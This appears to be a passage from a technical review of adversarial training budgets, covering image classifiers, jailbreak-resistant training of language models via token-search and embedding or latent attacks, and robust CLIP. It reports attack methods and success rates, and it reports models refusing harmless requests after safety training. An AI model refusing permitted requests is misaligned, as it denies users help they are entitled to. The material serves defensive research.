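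Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, propose averaging accuracy over all test budgets from zero to a maximum, Θ:

$$\text{average accuracy}(\Theta)=\frac{1}{\Theta}\int_0^{\Theta}A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A(ε) is accuracy at test budget ε. Applied to Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet results, with straight lines between the measured points, this gives:

| Test budgets | Fixed 16/255 (%) | IAAT (%) |
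|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8/255 | 50.47 | 60.10 |
| 8/255 to 16/255 | 43.59 | 39.29 |
| 0 to 16/255 | 47.03 | 49.69 |

The two accuracy curves cross near 10/255. IAAT has the higher average over the whole range because its lead at small budgets is bigger than its deficit at large ones, but extending the range far enough would give the fixed budget the higher average. The average is therefore useful only if its range matches the attacks one expects. A weak attack would also inflate the average, and these figures come from PGD aimed at random wrong classes.

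Xie and colleagues designed an adaptive method to do well across the whole curve. For each image, it finds a perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary. It then trims perturbations longer than average to the average length and shrinks them all by 10%. For example, perturbations of length 2, 4 and 9 have an average length of 5 and become 1.8, 3.6 and 4.5. Xie and colleagues report high accuracy over a range of budgets on several small datasets, but their tests don't include AutoAttack.

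### Larger gains from data and other changes to training

Several changes that leave the training budget at 8/255 improve both accuracies:

| Change | Network | Natural (points) | AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | WideResNet | +6.08 | +7.61 |
| Loss term based on a diffusion model (2026) | WideResNet-34-10 | +4.56 | +2.44 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | PreAct ResNet-18 | +2.45 | +2.31 |
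| Weight averaging alone | PreAct ResNet-18 | +1.89 | +2.38 |
| ReBAT | PreAct ResNet-18 | +0.25 | +3.62 |
| Three times as many epochs (2025) | ViT-B/2 | +0.57 | +1.21 |

The last three changes to PreAct ResNet-18 come from Wang and colleagues' comparisons. Weight averaging adds only half a second to a 132-second epoch. Adding distillation more than doubles the training time and brings little further benefit on this network.

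Wang and colleagues also combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Adding CutMix raised natural and robust accuracy by about a point each on WideResNet-34-10, but on the smaller PreAct ResNet-18 it lowered natural accuracy by 2.84 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.95. They attribute this to the smaller network underfitting. Training it for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised its final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%.

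In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, a recent paper on language models, Zhu, Liu and colleagues also claim to improve robustness without reducing accuracy on clean text. Their method learns how much weight to give the perturbation from each attack step. They compare it with PGD training at several step sizes on a film-review task, which comes closer to testing the frontier between natural and robust accuracy than a comparison at one setting would.

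For image classifiers, the choice of budget affects accuracy much less than data, architecture and compute do. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 (2025), trained with 50 million synthetic images, outperforms Yu and colleagues' standard PreAct ResNet-18 by 13.7 points in accuracy on clean images and 26.7 points under AutoAttack. The adaptive methods in the earlier table improve robust accuracy by at most about 2 points.

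An adaptive budget might still help a network like ViT-L/2, which was trained with a fixed budget of 8/255. The results with extra unlabelled images suggest the benefit would be small, because those images cut the gain from a slightly larger fixed budget by about two-thirds.

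## How are budgets chosen for language and vision-language models?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace a token or leave it alone, but can't change it slightly the way they could change a pixel value. Most attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse these prompts too, and the attack used in training needs some limit.

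Some researchers search over tokens, usually for text to add to the end of a request, and limit the length of that text and the number of search steps. Others alter the numbers inside the model and keep the change within a norm ball, as with images.

### Searching over tokens

Token search is slow because the attack has to try many candidate changes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted about 2,570 passes through the model to make one training example with R2D2, an earlier token-based method, compared with 20 for their own attack, which alters numbers inside the model.

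Training on short attacks may be enough to defend a language model against longer ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) derives, for a simplified model, that training on added text of length proportional to √M is enough to resist added text of length M. Under that rule, if an attacker adds four times as much text, the defender needs to train on only twice as much. The training budget can therefore be much smaller than the test budget, whereas for images the best training budget tends to equal the test budget or slightly exceed it.

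### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb these lists directly. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, their attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i$$

where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under this perturbation. A second set of ordinary conversations helps to keep the model useful.

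In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb the model's hidden activations. They do this at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate ε for each, and found that it usually worked better than perturbing one layer.

These budgets have no perceptual meaning. A person can look at an image altered by 8/255 and judge whether it still shows a frog, but a perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so there is no altered text to read. The scale of embeddings and activations is also arbitrary. If we doubled all the activations at one layer and adjusted the later weights to compensate, the model would behave the same, but the same ε would allow half as much relative change.

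### How researchers pick the radius

One solution is to set ε relative to the average length of the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues do this, so a value of 0.05 lets each embedding move by 5% of that length. Two unrelated embeddings of average length are about 1.4 times that length apart, so the perturbed embedding stays far from any other token. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same kind of scale for GPT-2 Small, with radii of 5%, 7.5% and 10%.

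Budgets set on a relative scale still differ between models. Xhonneux and colleagues use 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini, they report 0.1 in the main text but 0.3 in their list of settings for one of their two training methods.

Researchers usually choose budgets for hidden layers by trial and error, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that the best radius was 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B, 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best radius didn't rise steadily with model size, and the best layer also differed between models, so these results suggest no simple rule.

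Other researchers reuse one value of ε across models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets ε to 2.0 for three different models, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes choosing ε on Qwen3-8B and keeping it for other model families. In that paper, a larger ε always made attacks less successful, but raising it above 1 added little benefit.

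The step size, rather than the radius, may limit the attack with ε = 2.0. This attack takes 8 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If each step moves each activation by at most 0.001, and a token has 4,096 activations, then 8 steps can move that token by at most about 0.5, so a limit of 2.0 per token would never take effect. If the limit applies to the whole prompt instead, a long prompt could reach it.

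### Does a larger radius make the model more robust?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding radius of ε, the expected error under attack is at most

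$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values σ_i measure how much the embedding layer stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, which helps explain why perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself.

The formula also shows why the scale of ε matters. If σ_min is 1, a radius of 0.05 adds only 0.00000625 to the denominator, while a radius of 1 doubles it. But the formula gives an upper bound for a much simpler model and doesn't include the loss of usefulness. Fu and Wang's experiments on real language models all use ε = 0.05, so they don't test the predicted effect of ε.

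Xhonneux and colleagues did vary ε, but their descriptions of the results conflict. In the main text, they say that larger values make the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they report that raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 cut the loss of a token-search attack from 14.9 to almost zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose from 0 to about 39%. A low attack loss means the harmful answer has become likely, so by these figures the model became less robust and more useful.

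The evidence that perturbing embeddings helps at all is clearer. Continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of a token-search attack on Gemma-2B from 70% to 5%. A control run of the preference-based version, trained without attacks, lowered it by only 2.5 points, or one of the 40 test requests. The protection didn't always extend to other attacks. On Mistral-7B, an attack that rewrites the whole prompt still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%.

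### Lost usefulness and needless refusals

For a chat model, the equivalent of losing natural accuracy is answering ordinary questions less well and refusing harmless ones. Fu and Wang measured answer quality by how often a judge model rated each model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. The table compares six models before and after continuous adversarial training with the same radius.

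| Model | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) | Token-search attack before (%) | Token-search attack after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86 | 36.66 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96 | 15.76 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70 | 67.51 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99 | 45.71 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14 | 77.07 | 71.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96 | 41.75 | 41.8 | 18.0 |

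The win rate falls by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 75 for Mistral-7B. If the radius of 0.05 is an absolute distance, as in Fu and Wang's formula, it is a larger relative change for models whose embeddings have smaller norms, which could explain part of the difference. Training each model at several radii would test this explanation.

Fu and Wang's own method adds a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. It raises Vicuna-7B's win rate to 65.13% and Mistral-7B's to 29.09%, but lowers Llama-3.1-8B's to 29.74%. They also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the gains may not come from the penalty.

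Sheshadri and colleagues report much smaller losses for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Token-search attack succeeds (%) | Rewritten prompt succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 100.0 | 19.7 | 8.9 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The contrast with Fu and Wang may come partly from different measures. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a poor answer still counted as an answer.

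Standard tests can also miss refusals, because researchers often run multiple-choice tests without the formatting used in real chats. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this formatting can trigger refusals. With it, Zephyr-7B refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions after R2D2 training and 217 after continuous adversarial training. It refused none before either kind of training.

Another test used 40 harmless requests written in the same commanding style as the harmful training data. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded version, so it had partly learned to refuse a style of request. After continuous adversarial training, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B still answered all 40 requests, but Phi-3-Mini's answer rate fell from 97.5% to 65%.

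The problem isn't limited to adversarial training. Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless prompts. But more refusals don't guarantee more safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen to one model as its training budget grew.

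### Model size and attack strength

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as spotting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, a token-search attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

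Their adversarial training raises the attack strength on a schedule. The added text stays at ten tokens, but the number of search steps k grows from 8 to 64 over R rounds:

$$k=8+\frac{r}{R}\,(64-8)$$

They give the same reason as Yu and colleagues do for images, which is that if the attack's strength is fixed, the model becomes so robust that the attack rarely succeeds in later rounds. The search gets longer while the set of permitted changes stays the same, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum for images.

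Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more computation. The schedule complicates this comparison. The largest models train for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so their attacks strengthen at very different rates:

| Round | 12 billion parameters: search steps | 1 billion: search steps | 14 million: search steps |
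|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 64 | 43 | 13 |

By round 5, the largest model has trained on attacks with about five times as many steps as those used to train the smallest model. Some of its advantage per round may come from these stronger attacks.

Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during this training, unlike in most image experiments. One likely reason is that the attack only adds tokens and leaves the original text intact. In addition, at least 20% of the examples in each round are unaltered.

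Robustness carried over to attacks with 128 steps, twice the training maximum. It didn't carry over reliably, at any model size, to attacks that put the extra text at the start of the prompt instead of the end. The number of steps therefore describes only part of an attack's strength. Attackers also had an advantage when model size was fixed. If the defender doubled the computation spent on training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack. This advantage was smaller for larger models.

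### No direct comparison of fixed and adaptive budgets

No published study appears to compare fixed and adaptive budgets for language models directly. Howe and colleagues explain why they strengthen the attack but don't report a matching run at a fixed strength. For a fair comparison, that run would need the same total computation, since a schedule that averages about 36 steps takes less computation than one that uses 64 throughout.

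Some recent methods adapt parts of training other than the budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives harder adversarial examples more weight in the loss. *MixAT* (2025) combines token-based attacks with embedding perturbations and reports more robust models than earlier methods that used only one of the two.

Xhonneux and colleagues use a loss threshold to limit training, not to set the attack's strength. Once the loss on the refusal falls below 0.5, their method is meant to almost stop training on it, because training further made models refuse harmless requests. SAAT instead strengthens the attack when the loss is low. Doing the same with embedding attacks would be simple, but it could bring back the refusals of harmless requests that the threshold prevents.

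### Two image budgets for vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so an attacker can alter pixels and ε has its usual meaning again. Many of these models use CLIP to process images. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. It can also classify images without further training by finding the class name that best matches each one.

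Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned its image network on ImageNet at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They compared two methods. TeCoA, an earlier one, trains the network to match attacked images to their class names. Their own method, FARE, keeps the new network's output φ on an attacked image z close to the original network's output on the clean image x:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{original}}(x)\|_2^2$$

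The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets, against two of AutoAttack's component attacks.

| Image network | Training budget | Clean (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

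Doubling the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points for both methods. At a test budget of 4/255, it raises robust accuracy by 11.9 points for FARE and 4.9 for TeCoA. At a test budget of 2/255, it raises FARE's robust accuracy by 2.8 points but lowers TeCoA's by 1.3. The better training budget for a given test budget therefore depends on the training method. FARE trained at 4/255 also beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in all three columns, so the choice of method can matter more than the choice of budget.

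Schlarmann and colleagues then put these networks into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of it. They attacked LLaVA at 4/255 to make it output an exact sentence. The attack succeeded in all 150 trials with the original CLIP, in 2.0% with FARE trained at 2/255, and in none with FARE trained at 4/255. But the larger training budget made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. Its score on a test for this error fell from 84.5 with the original CLIP to 80.8 with FARE at 2/255 and 76.3 at 4/255.

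Robustness within a pixel budget may not extend to other attacks or to ordinary changes in images. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that networks trained to resist errors between specific classes, such as kinds of fox, remained vulnerable to attacks on broader ones, such as "canine". Their method attacks several levels of class at once and gives the image and the text separate budgets. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP handled natural variation in images worse than the original in most cases.
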